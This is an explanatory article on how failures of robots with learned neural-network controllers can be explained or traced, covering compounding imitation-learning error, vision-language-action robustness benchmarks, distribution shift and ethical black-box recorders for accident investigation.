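# Explaining and tracing the failures of robots with learned controllers

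## Learned robot controllers, and the difference between explaining a failure and tracing its cause

A learned robot controller is a neural network that turns a robot's sensor readings into actions. Engineers collect data, choose a network, and run a training procedure that adjusts the network's internal numbers until its outputs fit the data or earn a high score. They do not write the controller's rules by hand. Such controllers drive cars, guide robot arms and keep walking robots upright, and they sometimes fail in ways that surprise their builders.

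The question "why did the robot fail?" can be a request to explain the failure or to trace its cause. Explaining a failure means making it understandable to a particular audience, such as a hotel guest, a repair technician or a judge. Tracing a failure means using evidence to establish which earlier event, input, component or training example it depended on. A good investigation does both, but they require different work and face different obstacles.

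### What the controller does

In a robot arm that clears cups from a table, a camera takes an image and sensors measure the joint angles. Software combines these readings into a list of numbers called the observation. The network multiplies these numbers by stored values called weights, adds up the results, and passes the sums through simple nonlinear functions, repeating this process in each layer. The last layer outputs a short list of commands that specify how far to turn each joint and whether to close the gripper. The motors carry out the commands, the arm moves a little, the camera takes a new image, and the cycle repeats, usually many times a second.

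Roboticists call the mapping from observation to action a policy, and a network that learned this mapping from data is a learned policy. It computes $a_t = \pi_\theta(o_t)$, where $o_t$ is the observation at time $t$, $a_t$ is the action, and $\theta$ denotes the network's weights.

The policy and the robot form a closed loop, so each action changes what the robot senses next. If the arm nudges a cup instead of gripping it, the next image shows the cup somewhere else, perhaps tipping, and the policy has to act on that. People may notice the failure only when the cup is on the floor, well after the output that started it, and every output in between responded to a scene the robot had already changed.

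Training sets the weights. In imitation learning, a person steers the arm through the task many times while software records each observation and the action the person took. An optimiser then reduces the average gap $L$ between the policy's actions and the person's in small steps: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla_\theta L$, where $\eta$ is the step size and the gradient $\nabla_\theta L$ gives the direction in which the gap grows fastest. In reinforcement learning, the robot tries actions, a formula scores the results, and the optimiser shifts the weights toward actions that scored well. Neither method records reasons for actions, so if something like a rule about cup handles has formed, it exists only as a pattern spread over many weights.

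That is the source of opacity, which means that people can read out a network's full computation but cannot understand it. Opacity differs from secrecy, where a manufacturer withholds the weights, and from missing records, where, for example, nobody saved the camera image. A court order can end secrecy, and more storage can prevent future gaps in the records, but an opaque network stays opaque even when all its numbers are available.

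Neuro-robots are one of two families of robot that come up repeatedly in this literature. Their control follows features of nervous systems, usually through artificial neural networks or spiking ones, in which units exchange brief pulses whose timing carries information. Khan and Olds (2023) review their failures in *When neuro-robots go wrong*. They write that neuro-robots usually learn by Hebbian rules, which strengthen a connection when the units at both ends are active together, whereas most traditional robots use backpropagation, the standard way of computing the gradient above. They use the term broadly, counting humanoids such as SoftBank's Pepper and Boston Dynamics' Atlas as early-stage examples.

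The other, newer family is vision-language-action models, or VLAs. A VLA is a large network that takes camera images and a written instruction ("put the cup in the sink") and outputs robot movements. Older designs split this work among separate modules for language, object recognition and motion planning. An investigator can read the messages passed between those modules, such as "cup, 40 centimetres ahead", but a VLA may have no such messages.

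### Fault, error and failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004), brought together the established vocabulary that engineers use to describe failures and their causes. A failure is a departure from correct service, as experienced by the user. An error is a wrong condition inside the system that may lead to a failure. A fault is the cause of an error, and it can lie dormant for years. Laprie's *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems* describes a chain in which an activated fault produces an error, the error propagates until it becomes a failure, and the failure can cause a fault in whatever depends on the service. For example, a scratch on the lens of a robot arm's camera is a fault. When low sun strikes the scratch, a bright streak appears in the observation, which is an error. If the streak causes the gripper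 to miss an object and close on air, the missed grasp is a failure.

The term "fault" is hard to apply to a learned policy. The gripper may miss a cup even when the lens is clean, the wiring is sound and the software has no bugs. The cause could be a kind of cup missing from the training data, a wrong label or a badly chosen training score. None of these is a broken part, and nobody can point to the weight that is wrong.

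Avizienis, Laprie and Randell, in *Dependability and its Threats*, say that a system can fail even when it meets its specification, if the specification doesn't adequately describe the intended function. For a learned policy, the training data largely take the place of a specification. Whether an output counts as a failure then depends on what people wanted the robot to do, and they may not have decided that before it went wrong.

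### An explanation with no trace, and a trace with no explanation

The Henn na Hotel in Sasebo, Japan, opened in July 2015 with robots for staff. Churi, a doll-shaped assistant that Sharp developed with the resort company Huis Ten Bosch, stood beside the beds. *コンシェルジュロボット「ちゅーりーロボ」及び「ポーターロボット」*, a notice from the Japanese electronics industry association JEITA, mentions a plan to put one in each of 144 rooms. Churi could exchange greetings and adjust the heating and lights on spoken command. The Wall Street Journal's *Robot Hotel Loses Love for Robots* (2019) reports that Churi woke one guest, Yoshihisa Ishikawa, every few hours during the night by asking him to repeat what he had said. By six in the morning, he had worked out that his heavy snoring was triggering the robot.

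This is a very good explanation because anyone can follow it and it fits what the device said. A machine that asks for a repeat has presumably registered a sound as speech and then found no command in it. But it is weak as a trace of the cause, since it rests on one man's inference from a bad night, and the newspaper mentions no audio log or test. A noisy air conditioner or a defective microphone could have made the device say the same thing.

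Later retellings are more confident but add no evidence. Communications of the ACM's *Humans Are Needed in the Robotic Loop* presents the snoring account as fact. Kodama writes in *ロボットホテルの可能性と課題*, a study of robot hotels, that the hotel dropped about half of its 243 robots because of complaints such as this one. Multiple complaints make Ishikawa's inference more likely, but they don't test it. A test would have been easy. Someone could have played a recording of snoring to one Churi in an empty room, left another in silence, and counted the prompts from each. With saved audio from that night, an engineer could also have run the same software on the sounds with and without the snores. Nothing in these accounts suggests that anyone tried either test.

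Suppose a delivery robot swerves off a kerb, and its computer has saved the camera frames, the network's weights and the software version. An engineer runs the network on the frame from the moment of the swerve and gets the same hard-left command. When she runs it on the previous frame, the command is to go straight ahead. This repeatable test traces the wrong command a short way back, to the network's output for that frame, and rules out the wheels and the radio link as its source.

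If the robot's owner then asks her why the network turned left, she can hand over the complete calculation, an enormous list of arithmetically correct multiplications, but she has no explanation such as "it turned because it took the shadow for a wall". She could make one up, and the owner might well be satisfied, but nothing in the replay would support it.

Explaining a failure and tracing its cause can differ even for a single mishap. Weber and Wermter (2020), in *Integrating Intrinsic and Extrinsic Explainability*, imagine that NICO, a child-sized research humanoid, picks up the wrong object after a spoken command. NICO either got the command wrong or misclassified the object. If it got the command wrong, a method that scores each word by its influence on the output can pick out the words that mattered, and NICO can say them aloud. If it misclassified the object, the same kind of method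 scores pixels and produces a heatmap. The heatmap might give an engineer a clue, but NICO can't convey it to a partner across the table with only speech, gestures and a few facial expressions. The paper reports no trial of this scenario.

### The argument that robots inherit the limits of AI

Khan and Olds hold that the difficulty of explaining AI in general carries over to neuro-robots. Set out in steps, their reasoning is this:

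1. A neuro-robot acts through AI algorithms, often on hardware modelled on nervous tissue, in surroundings that keep changing.
2. Neuroscience cannot fill in the account of such a machine, since it has no complete theory of how brains work. (Having noted this, Khan and Olds confine themselves to the algorithms.)
3. For the algorithms, an explanation of why failures happen is not easily available. Existing methods give partial answers, which can change when the user alters a single setting.
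4. Therefore the explainability of AI largely limits the explainability of neuro-robots.
5. As AI becomes more explainable, neuro-robots will too.

The paper's step 4 assumes, without stating it, that an account of a robot's failure must include an account of its network. This is sometimes true. In the kerb case, tracing the failure leads to the network's weights, and more facts about wheels or radio links would not help trace it further. VLAs probably make such cases more common, since more of the robot's behaviour depends on one network, with fewer readable intermediate messages.

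In other cases the premise is false, as several classifications of robot failure reviewed by Khan and Olds help to show. Steinbauer's classification, based on the RoboCup robot competitions, divides failures into interaction, algorithms, software and hardware. Brooks's includes data that arrive late, incomplete or more times than they should. Someone can use a time-stamped log to find a late message without knowing anything about the network that was waiting for it. Khan and Olds consider interaction and algorithm failures more pertinent to neuro-robots, which seems fair, but they don't count the failures under each heading, so it is hard to say how much of the problem their argument covers.

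A record of events can be enough to trace a robot's failure, without any theory of how its software works. Michael Sayre, whose company Cognicept supplies remote operators to robot firms, told Communications of the ACM about a hotel delivery robot that was sending strange error codes. His staff checked the video and found that a drunk wedding guest had carried the robot up to his room and was showing it to friends.

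Step 5 has a different weakness. A robot can be harder to explain than the network inside it, as the pixel half of the NICO example suggests. Weber and Wermter point out that most explanation methods mark features of the input, and that people do not think in pixels or sound frequencies. Better heatmaps would help an engineer but not the robot's human partner. Khan and Olds recognize the need for explanations that are trustworthy and friendly in form, but progress in explaining AI does not by itself produce them.

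Much of the trouble comes from how Khan and Olds define explainability. They call a neuro-robot explainable if an account of its workings lets "the average person" grasp why it behaves as it does. This definition considers only whether people understand the account, so it doesn't separate explaining a failure from tracing its cause. The snoring story meets it even if the story is false, while the engineer's replay fails, even if it is sound, because the average person couldn't follow it. Yet the paper treats explainability as urgent partly because of a duty of complete traceability, which it compares to an aircraft's flight data recorder. Flight recorders provide data for accident investigators, and average passengers never see it. A robot that logged everything could meet a duty of that kind without becoming any easier for the average person to understand.

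Khan and Olds also name causes with some assurance. They attribute the Henn na failure to speech-recognition errors and a car's collision with a white truck to problems with feature extraction. These claims trace each failure to a part of the machine, yet in the same paper they find that explanations of failures are not readily available. Both positions can hold only if it is possible to locate a cause without making it understandable. Even then, the Henn na claim needs evidence that they do not give.

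Khan and Olds favour a remedy from memory research, where biologists identify the cells that fire together in a particular memory, switch them off with light, and see whether the animal still recalls it. They suggest a similar framework for AI, which they say is untested. Switching a part off to see what depends on it is a way of tracing a failure's cause, and other researchers had already made it central to a much more hopeful view of neuro-robots.

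### The argument that behaviour helps to explain the network

Chen, Hwu and colleagues (2020), in *Neurorobots as a Means Toward Neuroethology and Explainable AI*, start from how biologists study brains, which are also hard to read directly. In neuroethology, researchers observe an animal in near-natural conditions while recording its neurons or interfering with its brain circuits. They can study a neurorobot in the same way but with far more control, because they can log every artificial neuron and every change in the connections throughout the robot's life, and disable any part at will. Since the network has a body, they can also match its activity to visible events, so the robot's behaviour and its network activity help to explain each other.

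One of their examples, the Whiskerbot, navigates with artificial rat whiskers. In the log of a thirty-second run, the signal for "turn toward the stimulus" jumps about 16 seconds in, when a whisker touches a pen. The robot then goes back to exploring. Anyone who watches the robot while following the log can see what that signal is for.

Matching a log to behaviour shows only that the two are correlated. The stronger evidence in the review comes from experiments that changed the controller and observed the effect. Randall Beer and his colleagues disabled parts of a simulated insect's controller and found that it generated fast gaits centrally, while slow gaits depended more on sensory input. Xing and colleagues sent a robot to find a series of outdoor locations and varied its simulated level of serotonin, a chemical messenger that biologists associate with patience. The robot found every location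 when the level was high and skipped some when it was low. If a skipped location counts as a failure, the experiment traces it to the low serotonin level, since raising the level stops the skipping, and also lets us explain it in everyday terms as impatience.

It works so neatly because the researchers had built the serotonin level into the network and knew what it was for. That makes the argument harder to extend to other networks. The owner of any deep network has full access to it, so access does not set neuro-robots apart, and opacity is by definition a problem that remains despite full access. Chen and colleagues mostly have the further advantage of a network laid out in groups with known roles, often modelled on named brain regions. In some cases the network is also tiny. One robot located cricket song using four neurons. The parts of a large network trained end to end do not come with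 known roles. The review does include a robot that chased another using a trained image network. According to the review, visualisations of that network's processing can help to explain it, but the review does not report a failure that anyone explained in this way.

Chen and colleagues write that, in many cases, the lesson was a plausible mechanism for a behaviour. Plausibility is a reasonable goal when the question is how an owl or a rat might do something, since a working robot shows that the proposed circuit could do the job. It is not enough to trace the cause of a particular robot's failure, because several mechanisms may be plausible when only one of them operated. Most of their examples are also robots that did what their builders hoped.

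The two sides are closer than their conclusions suggest. Olds co-signed the editorial for the collection that included Chen and colleagues' article. In that editorial, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence and Neuroscience*, Krichmar, Olds and colleagues (2021) endorse the point that full access to an artificial brain during behaviour makes it more explainable. They also note that accepted practice after a serious human failure is to look for root causes, and they expect people to demand an account when AI fails. Two years later, Khan and Olds recommend Chen and colleagues' article as further reading but do not answer its argument. The two views are compatible if the average person's understanding of a deployed machine is treated as separate from a researcher's understanding of a laboratory robot.

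In practice, interference also requires the researcher to run the robot again in nearly the same situation, with and without the change. This is routine in a laboratory arena. At the Henn na Hotel, someone could have done it in an afternoon with a Churi and a recording, but the hotel had removed Churi by the time The Wall Street Journal reported the story, and the reports do not say whether its speech recogniser was a neural network. That inquiry was stopped by a lack of records before the opacity of a network could become an obstacle. The engineer with the saved frame from the kerb has all the records she needs to reproduce the swerve, but she cannot give a reason for it because the network itself is opaque.

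## How imperfect training data and field conditions produce failures that are hard to reconstruct

Training produced the weights behind the delivery robot's swerve, so the search for a cause soon leads to the training data. In imitation learning, these data are demonstrations, which are recordings of runs steered by a human. Each demonstration takes someone time to record, so a dataset tends to cover few rooms, camera positions and ways of doing the job.

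### What can be wrong with the data

The simplest flaw in training data is a gap, a situation that no demonstration covers. If a robot arm starts every demonstration in the same folded pose, training doesn't teach the policy how to start from any other pose. The network still outputs a command, because it computes one for every input, and the arm tends to move smoothly to the wrong place.

In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) came close to testing experimentally whether gaps in training data cause failures. They further trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT, an openly available VLA, on more than 20,000 successful simulated runs in more varied scenes. Its success rate under changed camera views rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, which is good evidence that missing data caused most of those failures. Its success rate from unfamiliar starting poses rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%, so the extra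 data did not remove that weakness, whatever its cause.

Wrong labels cause a different kind of problem. The label for an observation is the action the demonstrator took, and it can be wrong because the camera's clock lags behind the arm's, or because someone filed a clip of the arm lifting the soup under "pick up the sauce". Random errors partly cancel when the optimiser averages over many examples, leaving a policy that is only imprecise. Constant errors don't cancel, so if every label is two centimetres too far left, the policy will reach two centimetres too far left and still pass any check that compares its outputs with the same labels.

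Demonstrations that are each correct can also conflict. Suppose half the demonstrators steer round a vase on the left ($a=-1$) and half on the right ($a=+1$). A policy that minimises the average squared difference from their actions, $\tfrac12(\hat a+1)^2+\tfrac12(\hat a-1)^2$, outputs $\hat a=0$ and drives into the vase. Diffusion policies, which start from random numbers and refine them into an action, can steer to one side instead. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) describes this ability to represent several strategies as the usual reason for using such models.

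This ability makes failures harder to investigate, because the action now depends partly on a random draw. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RoboCasa-Shift*, tested whether a policy would repeat its actions from an identical simulated start. The actions changed unless they fixed the seed, the number from which software generates its random numbers. If a kitchen robot saved its camera images but not its seed, a replay may not reproduce the failure.

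The last imperfection is an accidental correlation. If a soup can stood in the same spot in every demonstration, "reach for the can" and "reach for that spot" fit the data equally well. Fei and colleagues found that several VLAs performed well with extra objects on the table but much worse when the target was in a new position. They also gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction, and on one group of tasks its success rate hardly changed. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, success fell to nearly zero, and the arm tended to reach for the old target.

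*LIBERO-VPro* (2026) tested $\pi_{0.5}$, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, in simulation with part or all of the target hidden from the cameras. The model still succeeded in 93% of runs, compared with 97% normally. Putting another object where the target usually stood reduced success to 22%. On a physical arm, the same swap cut $\pi_{0.5}$ from ten successes in ten pick-and-place trials to one in ten. Ten trials is a small sample, but the drop is large and consistent with the simulation results.

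These imperfections can all produce the same visible failure. A gripper may close on air because the training data didn't cover the situation, because the labels were shifted, or because the controller averaged two demonstrators or memorized a location. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, studies mixed-quality demonstrations and accidental correlations separately with influence functions, which estimate how much a result depends on particular training examples. Someone who has only a video of the missed grasp can't tell these causes apart, and the video may not show the relevant moment.

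### How a small error grows

Errors in imitation learning compound because one mistake in a closed loop can lead to more, whereas a classifier that mislabels one photograph can still label the next one correctly. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) shows that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the task's length. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) restates the result in a form that is easy to work through.

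Let $\epsilon$ be the probability that the policy's action differs from the demonstrator's, measured in situations the demonstrator got into. Let $T$ be the number of steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and let $J$ be the expected total cost of a run. Then the policy $\hat\pi$ and the demonstrator $\pi^*$ satisfy

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + \epsilon T^2 .$$

One factor of $T$ arises because the policy can leave the demonstrator's path at any of $T$ steps, so the probability that it does so somewhere is at most $\epsilon T$. The other arises because, once off the path, the robot meets observations that the demonstrations never contained. Its error rate is then no longer described by $\epsilon$, and it may get every remaining step wrong, making at most $T$ errors.

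With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $T = 200$, at most one run in five leaves the path. Each of those runs can add up to 200 to the total cost, so the expected extra cost is at most 40. If every error stayed isolated and added only one step's cost, the expected extra cost would be $\epsilon T = 0.2$.

The figure of 40 is an upper bound, and most tasks should produce fewer mistakes. Ross and colleagues mention an example by Kääriäinen in which each output becomes the next input, so one wrong output makes the following ones wrong until a second error cancels it. With the same numbers, their formula for that case gives about 17.7 expected mistakes, which is less than half the upper bound but nearly 90 times 0.2.

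The bound is much lower when the demonstrator can recover from the policy's mistakes. It falls to $u\epsilon T$, which is 1 for $u = 5$, if a single wrong action adds at most $u$ to the total cost when the demonstrator takes over straight afterwards, and if the policy keeps its error rate at $\epsilon$ in the situations it gets *itself* into. To reach this bound, Ross and colleagues propose DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The policy runs, an expert supplies the right action for each situation it reached, and engineers add those pairs to the data and retrain. They repeat this cycle so that the data covers the situations the policy's own mistakes lead to.

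*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) recounts later theory in which compounding error looks fairly benign for discrete choices, such as words or chess moves. A suitable training loss can even remove the penalty for longer tasks. For continuous actions, such as joint angles, Simchowitz and colleagues prove that the error can grow exponentially with $T$. This can happen even in a stable system, where the effects of small disturbances fade on their own, if both the demonstrator and the imitating policy are smooth and deterministic.

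One proof constructs two systems for which the training data are too sparse to distinguish one from the other. Each system has a demonstrator that stabilises it but would destabilise the other, so a policy that imitates the data well is bound to destabilise one of them. In a simulation of such a system, a controller that did nothing ended up with smaller errors than every learned policy.

That system was chosen to be hard, and the theorem leaves ways to limit how errors compound. Compounding is weaker for policies that commit to several actions before observing again (action chunking) and for diffusion policies, both now common in robotics. Well-spread demonstrations also reduce it. If the system is unstable to begin with, as a robot balancing on two legs is, no method that learns from demonstrations alone can rule out exponential growth in errors.

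The decisive error may come long before the visible failure. An arm might grip a bowl slightly off-centre at step 12 and drop it only at step 150, when it tilts the bowl over the sink.

Researchers who need a starting time for a failure have to define one. Wang and colleagues split each simulated kitchen task into ordered subgoals and record the first one the robot never finished. They warn that this doesn't identify the exact moment the failure began. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) needed an onset to train a failure detector. They set it at either the last step at which the robot drops the object or the step by which a fixed share of successful runs had reached the stage that the failed run never reached, whichever comes earlier. This rule is sensible for labeling training data, but it could still place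 the start of the bowl's failure at the drop.

### What happens when the camera or the arm moves

Robots failed often in the field well before VLAs existed. Khan and Olds cite an estimate that field robots usually go only a few hours between failures, and add that even trained roboticists don't fully know what causes them. They don't break the estimate down by robot or task, so it is useful mainly as history. They also describe the finals of the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a contest for disaster-response robots, where many robots fell over, some repeatedly. Newer evidence comes mostly from simulators and is reported as successful runs instead of hours between failures.

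Fei and colleagues started from LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tasks in which an arm follows instructions to move household objects. They tested ten VLAs, changing one of seven factors at a time: object layout, camera viewpoint, the arm's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, lighting, background and image noise. The resulting benchmark has 10,030 tasks. Changes to the camera viewpoint and starting pose reduced success the most. $\pi_0$, the predecessor of $\pi_{0.5}$, fell from 94.2% success to 15.8% with a changed camera viewpoint and to 6.6% with a changed starting pose. OpenVLA-OFT fell from 97.1% to 59.7% and 37.2%, respectively. New lighting reduced the success rates of these two models by less than 15 percentage points each.

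The paper understates these perturbations by calling them modest. Some of the camera changes doubled the distance to the scene or shifted the viewpoint by tens of degrees, and a person steering the arm from that video feed might also struggle.

Results from 2026 on the same benchmark are better overall but very uneven. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% across all the changes, 96.2% from altered starting poses and 60.9% under camera changes. Weakness to altered starting poses is therefore not inherent to learned policies. In *RoboSeed* (2026), a model that scores 96.75% on standard LIBERO gets 94.92% under new lighting, 65.67% with a moved camera and 60.77% from new starting poses. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) reports averages of 58.26% for camera changes and 60.35% for robot changes across six open models. The newer model in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action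 Models* (2026) still drops to 9.8% when the camera moves.

Homes and workplaces would rarely change a camera as drastically as the harder tests do, so small disturbances matter more for deployment. In *LIBERO-RIG*, Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026) kept every LIBERO task fixed and altered only the robot's hardware and setup, in eleven ways and at five severities. They ran 881,500 simulated episodes with nine VLAs. At the lowest severity, which includes a camera twisted by two degrees, average success fell only from 93.2% to 91.4%. It fell to 76.7% at the middle severity and 50.9% at the highest. At the middle severity, remounting the main camera elsewhere cut success nearly in half.

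All of this measures distribution shift, a difference between the situations in the training data and those met in use, and it establishes what causes failures across groups of runs. If a policy succeeds 94% of the time with the camera in one place and 16% with it in another, the camera's position affects its success rate. But any particular failure after the camera is moved may have had another cause, since the policy also fails 6% of the time with the camera in the first position.

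### Policies that score alike and behave differently

A high score on standard tests is a poor guide to how a policy will cope with such changes. In *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), two models succeed on 94% and 95% of clean tests, but under a mixture of disturbances the first succeeds on 58.33% and the second on 49.67%. Cui and colleagues give the clearest figures. Five of their models score within one percentage point of each other on standard LIBERO, and the table shows their success rates under three kinds of change, averaged over the five severity levels.

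| Model | Standard tests | Main camera remounted | Commands rotated by calibration error | Control loop at the wrong rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 97.6% | 29.5% | 96.8% | 55.7% |
| Cosmos Policy | 97.3% | 77.4% | 78.1% | 41.9% |
| OFT-Plus | 97.0% | 78.7% | 66.3% | 65.3% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 96.9% | 74.2% | 75.1% | 84.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.6% | 59.0% | 67.3% | 66.1% |

The first column alone gives a buyer no reason to prefer one model over another. But a buyer would avoid X-VLA if they expected people to bump the camera, and would choose it if they expected poor calibration.

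Machine-learning researchers use the term underspecification for cases where the training data and tests are consistent with several rules, so a policy that follows any of them earns the same score. For example, "reach for the can" and "reach for the usual spot" produce the same behavior in every test where the can is in its usual spot. Only a test with the can somewhere else reveals which rule the policy learned, and nobody can list in advance every pair of rules that will need to be distinguished this way. An investigator therefore can't tell from a certified 97% success rate which rule the policy was following when it failed.

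The five models differ in design as well as in what they learned, so they are an imperfect demonstration. X-VLA outputs the position the hand should reach, whereas some others output a small movement from its current position. Cui and colleagues suggest that a fixed target lets the arm keep correcting a calibration error, while errors in successive small movements can accumulate. The cleanest comparison would train one network design several times on the same data and change only the random starting weights. OpenVLA-OFT and OFT-Plus come fairly close because they share a design, though OFT-Plus had further training on varied scenes. Their scores differ by 0.4 points on standard tests and by almost 20 when the camera moves.

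### Causes outside the network

Some of the changes in Cui and colleagues' benchmark do not alter the camera image. When the arm executes commands too strongly or in a slightly rotated frame, the policy receives an ordinary image and returns an ordinary command, but the arm's movement doesn't match that command. The extra visual training used for OFT-Plus did not meaningfully improve performance on these faults.

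One experiment shows how much the location of a fault matters. Researchers corrupted the arm's reported position before it reached OpenVLA-OFT, and success on one group of tasks stayed at 97%, presumably because the policy was locating the arm from camera images. When they added two centimetres of the same kind of noise to the position estimate used by the motor controller, success fell from 96% to 47%, although the network and its weights were unchanged.

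Timing errors can do similar harm on real hardware. *LIBERO-VPro* delayed one of a physical robot's two cameras by a single planning cycle, and $\pi_{0.5}$'s success on a pick-and-place task fell from ten trials in ten to two in ten. The same delay did not reduce its success on a shorter task, where the arm only had to move an object across the table, so an engineer who tested the delay only on that task would have ruled it out as a cause.

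A cause can also lie in the robot's surroundings. For example, a humanoid might hang from a safety tether with its feet just off the floor while its balancing policy runs. During training, pushing down with a foot always moved the body. Here the push has no effect, so the next reading shows the same lean, and the policy may command increasingly strong pushes until the legs thrash. A replay would show that the network computed every command from its input as usual. An engineer could correctly blame either the tether or the lack of dangling robots in the training data, because changing either would have prevented the thrashing. But joint angles and motor currents don't show that the robot was tethered, so she can consider the tether only if something else recorded it.

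### Why restaging a failure may not bring it back

The obvious way to test any of these suspicions is to recreate the scene and watch what happens. Wang and colleagues' results show how exactly the scene has to be recreated. They ran Nvidia's VLA, GR00T N1.5, through 80 simulated kitchen episodes, and it failed 21. They then repeated each episode with the same objects, starting state and random seed, but with the lights dimmed by a fifth.

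The change in light altered the outcome of 13 of the 80 episodes, but the overall success rate barely moved and so hid the effect. Seven successes became failures, and six of the original 21 failures became successes. Rotating the camera by no more than about two degrees changed eight outcomes, four in each direction, which left the success rate unchanged. Compounding error is a likely reason, since a slightly different first movement puts the arm in a slightly different place for the second.

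Suppose a household robot drops a pan in the late afternoon, and a technician restages the scene the next morning. This time the robot lifts the pan without trouble. The failure could have depended on the light, on a camera that someone has since bumped, or on the random seed. The successful rerun fits all of these explanations, so it gives the technician no reason to prefer one. Wang and colleagues could tell that light had made the difference in their six recovered failures because the simulator let them hold everything else fixed. The technician can't do that in a kitchen, and the inquiry would probably stop for lack of records before anyone needed to understand the network.

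With a full log and an accurate simulator, the technician could repeat the drop, restore the light, the camera and the calibration one at a time, and find which of them the drop depended on. But because the policy is opaque, she couldn't tell from its weights whether it had learned to reach for the pan or for the place where pans usually stand. To find out, she would have to move the pan and run the robot again.

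## What a robot's recorded data can and cannot establish

The technician who couldn't reproduce the dropped pan had no record of that afternoon's light, the camera's position or the random seed. Air accident investigators rarely start with so little, because large aircraft have carried flight data recorders since 1958. In *The case for an ethical black box*, Winfield and Jirotka (2017) proposed that robots carry a similar device to continuously record sensor readings and relevant internal states. They argued that it would be critical to discovering how and why a robot caused an accident.

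### What an ethical black box records

*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) turns the proposal into a draft open standard for robots that interact with people. Any manufacturer may implement it for free, as a separate device or as software inside the robot. Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so recording shouldn't affect what the robot does.

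One record in the log identifies the robot, its maker and a responsible person, and another keeps count of what the log holds. The rest describe the robot in operation, and each has a date, a time in milliseconds and a checksum, a short number computed from the record's contents and used to detect later corruption. An operating record can include touch, infrared, gyroscope and temperature readings, sound clips, still images, and the user's commands with the robot's replies. For each motor, one field gives the position the controller demanded and another gives the position the motor reached. An investigator could tell from those two fields alone that an arm had not moved as its network commanded.

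The draft also includes a field for the robot's decision, with room for a reason. In its example, a wheeled robot has eight infrared sensors. Sensor 6 reads 0.23, sensor 7 reads 0.15, and the other six read 0.05. The decision field contains the code 0020 and the words "obstacle detected", which Winfield and colleagues interpret as a left turn to avoid an obstacle on the right. An investigator can check the stated reason against the readings, and in this case they agree.

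Recording a reason for a turn works when a programmer wrote the rule for turning and the words that explain it. A learned policy outputs only motor commands. The manufacturer could leave the reason blank, as the draft allows, or have a second program write one, but someone would then have to check whether that reason was true. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) claims that an ethical black box would let an investigator discover "exactly why the robot made an incorrect decision". This is plausible for the system the claim concerns, an ethical governor, which is a module that reasons explicitly about whether an action is acceptable. A large network's internal states would still be opaque even if they were recorded.

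Winfield and colleagues propose low default recording rates, which manufacturers can change: one sensor and motor record every two seconds and one camera image every ten. A policy that acts ten times a second issues twenty commands between two sensor and motor records. A delivery robot at walking pace (about 1.4 metres a second) travels almost three metres between those records and 14 metres between images, so it could swerve off a kerb entirely between two images.

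The log also has a fixed size, and once it is full, each new record overwrites the oldest. At the default rates a robot writes about 36 records a minute, so a log of 400 records, the number in one of the draft's examples, would hold about eleven minutes. A robot that went back to work after an accident would soon overwrite its records of the accident. Winfield says in Robohub's *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022) that the draft is incomplete and covers only the data and their format. The draft does not specify who must stop the recording after an accident or who may read the log.

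Winfield and Jirotka's project, RoboTIPS, has tried the idea in staged accidents. In July 2022, five volunteers acted out an accident with the humanoid robot Pepper as a care robot. Two investigators, an accident expert and a robot safety expert, examined the scene, questioned the witnesses and read the robot's logs. According to RoboTIPS, they correctly deduced the robot's part in the accident. In 2023 the team staged only the inquiry. In the scenario, a software virus had changed a toy dog's behaviour, which distressed a girl, and the investigators found the cause of the misbehaviour from testimony and the log. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes a third exercise, which again used logged data alongside witnesses' accounts.

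These exercises are decent evidence that people can run such an inquiry and that a log helps them reconstruct events. They are much weaker evidence about learned policies, because Pepper followed a predefined behaviour in the 2022 exercise. The investigators therefore had a script to recover, and the organisers knew the right answer in advance. It is also hard to say how much the log added to the testimony, because RoboTIPS doesn't report a comparison group that worked without the log.

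### What an exact replay needs

For a learned policy, the most useful thing to do with a log is to run the network again on what it received. The policy formula $a_t = \pi_\theta(o_t)$ leaves out two things that many real policies depend on. A fuller version is

$$a_t = \pi_\theta(o_t, h_t, z_t),$$

where $h_t$ is whatever the policy carries over from earlier steps, such as past images, and $z_t$ stands for the random numbers it draws. An exact replay needs all of these together with the weights $\theta$, the software around the network, and the times at which data arrived.

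**Raw inputs.** Replaying a network's decision requires the observation it received. A JPEG copy of the image is only a partial substitute, because compression discards detail and the replay then runs the network on a slightly different picture. This usually won't matter, but it can when the network scored two actions almost equally.

**Version and weights.** Manufacturers update robots remotely, so the network in the robot a week after an accident may not be the one that failed. A version number or checksum identifies the right file, but someone must also have kept a copy. Investigators also need the surrounding software, because it crops and rescales images before the network receives them. The 2022 draft makes the robot's version number optional and has no field for weights or seeds, though a manufacturer could put both in the fields reserved for manufacturers' use.

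When the random seed is missing from the log, an engineer can run the policy on the same observation with a thousand different seeds. If the robot turns left in 300 of those runs, she has shown that the policy could produce the left turn and had roughly a 30% chance of doing so, but she can't show that the random draw on that day produced it.

**Timing.** A log may give an image and a joint reading the same timestamp even though the image reached the network one cycle late. If an engineer replays the log and pairs the two, she gives the network an input it never had. When a policy commits to several actions at once, the command at the moment of the accident may be based on an image taken a second earlier.

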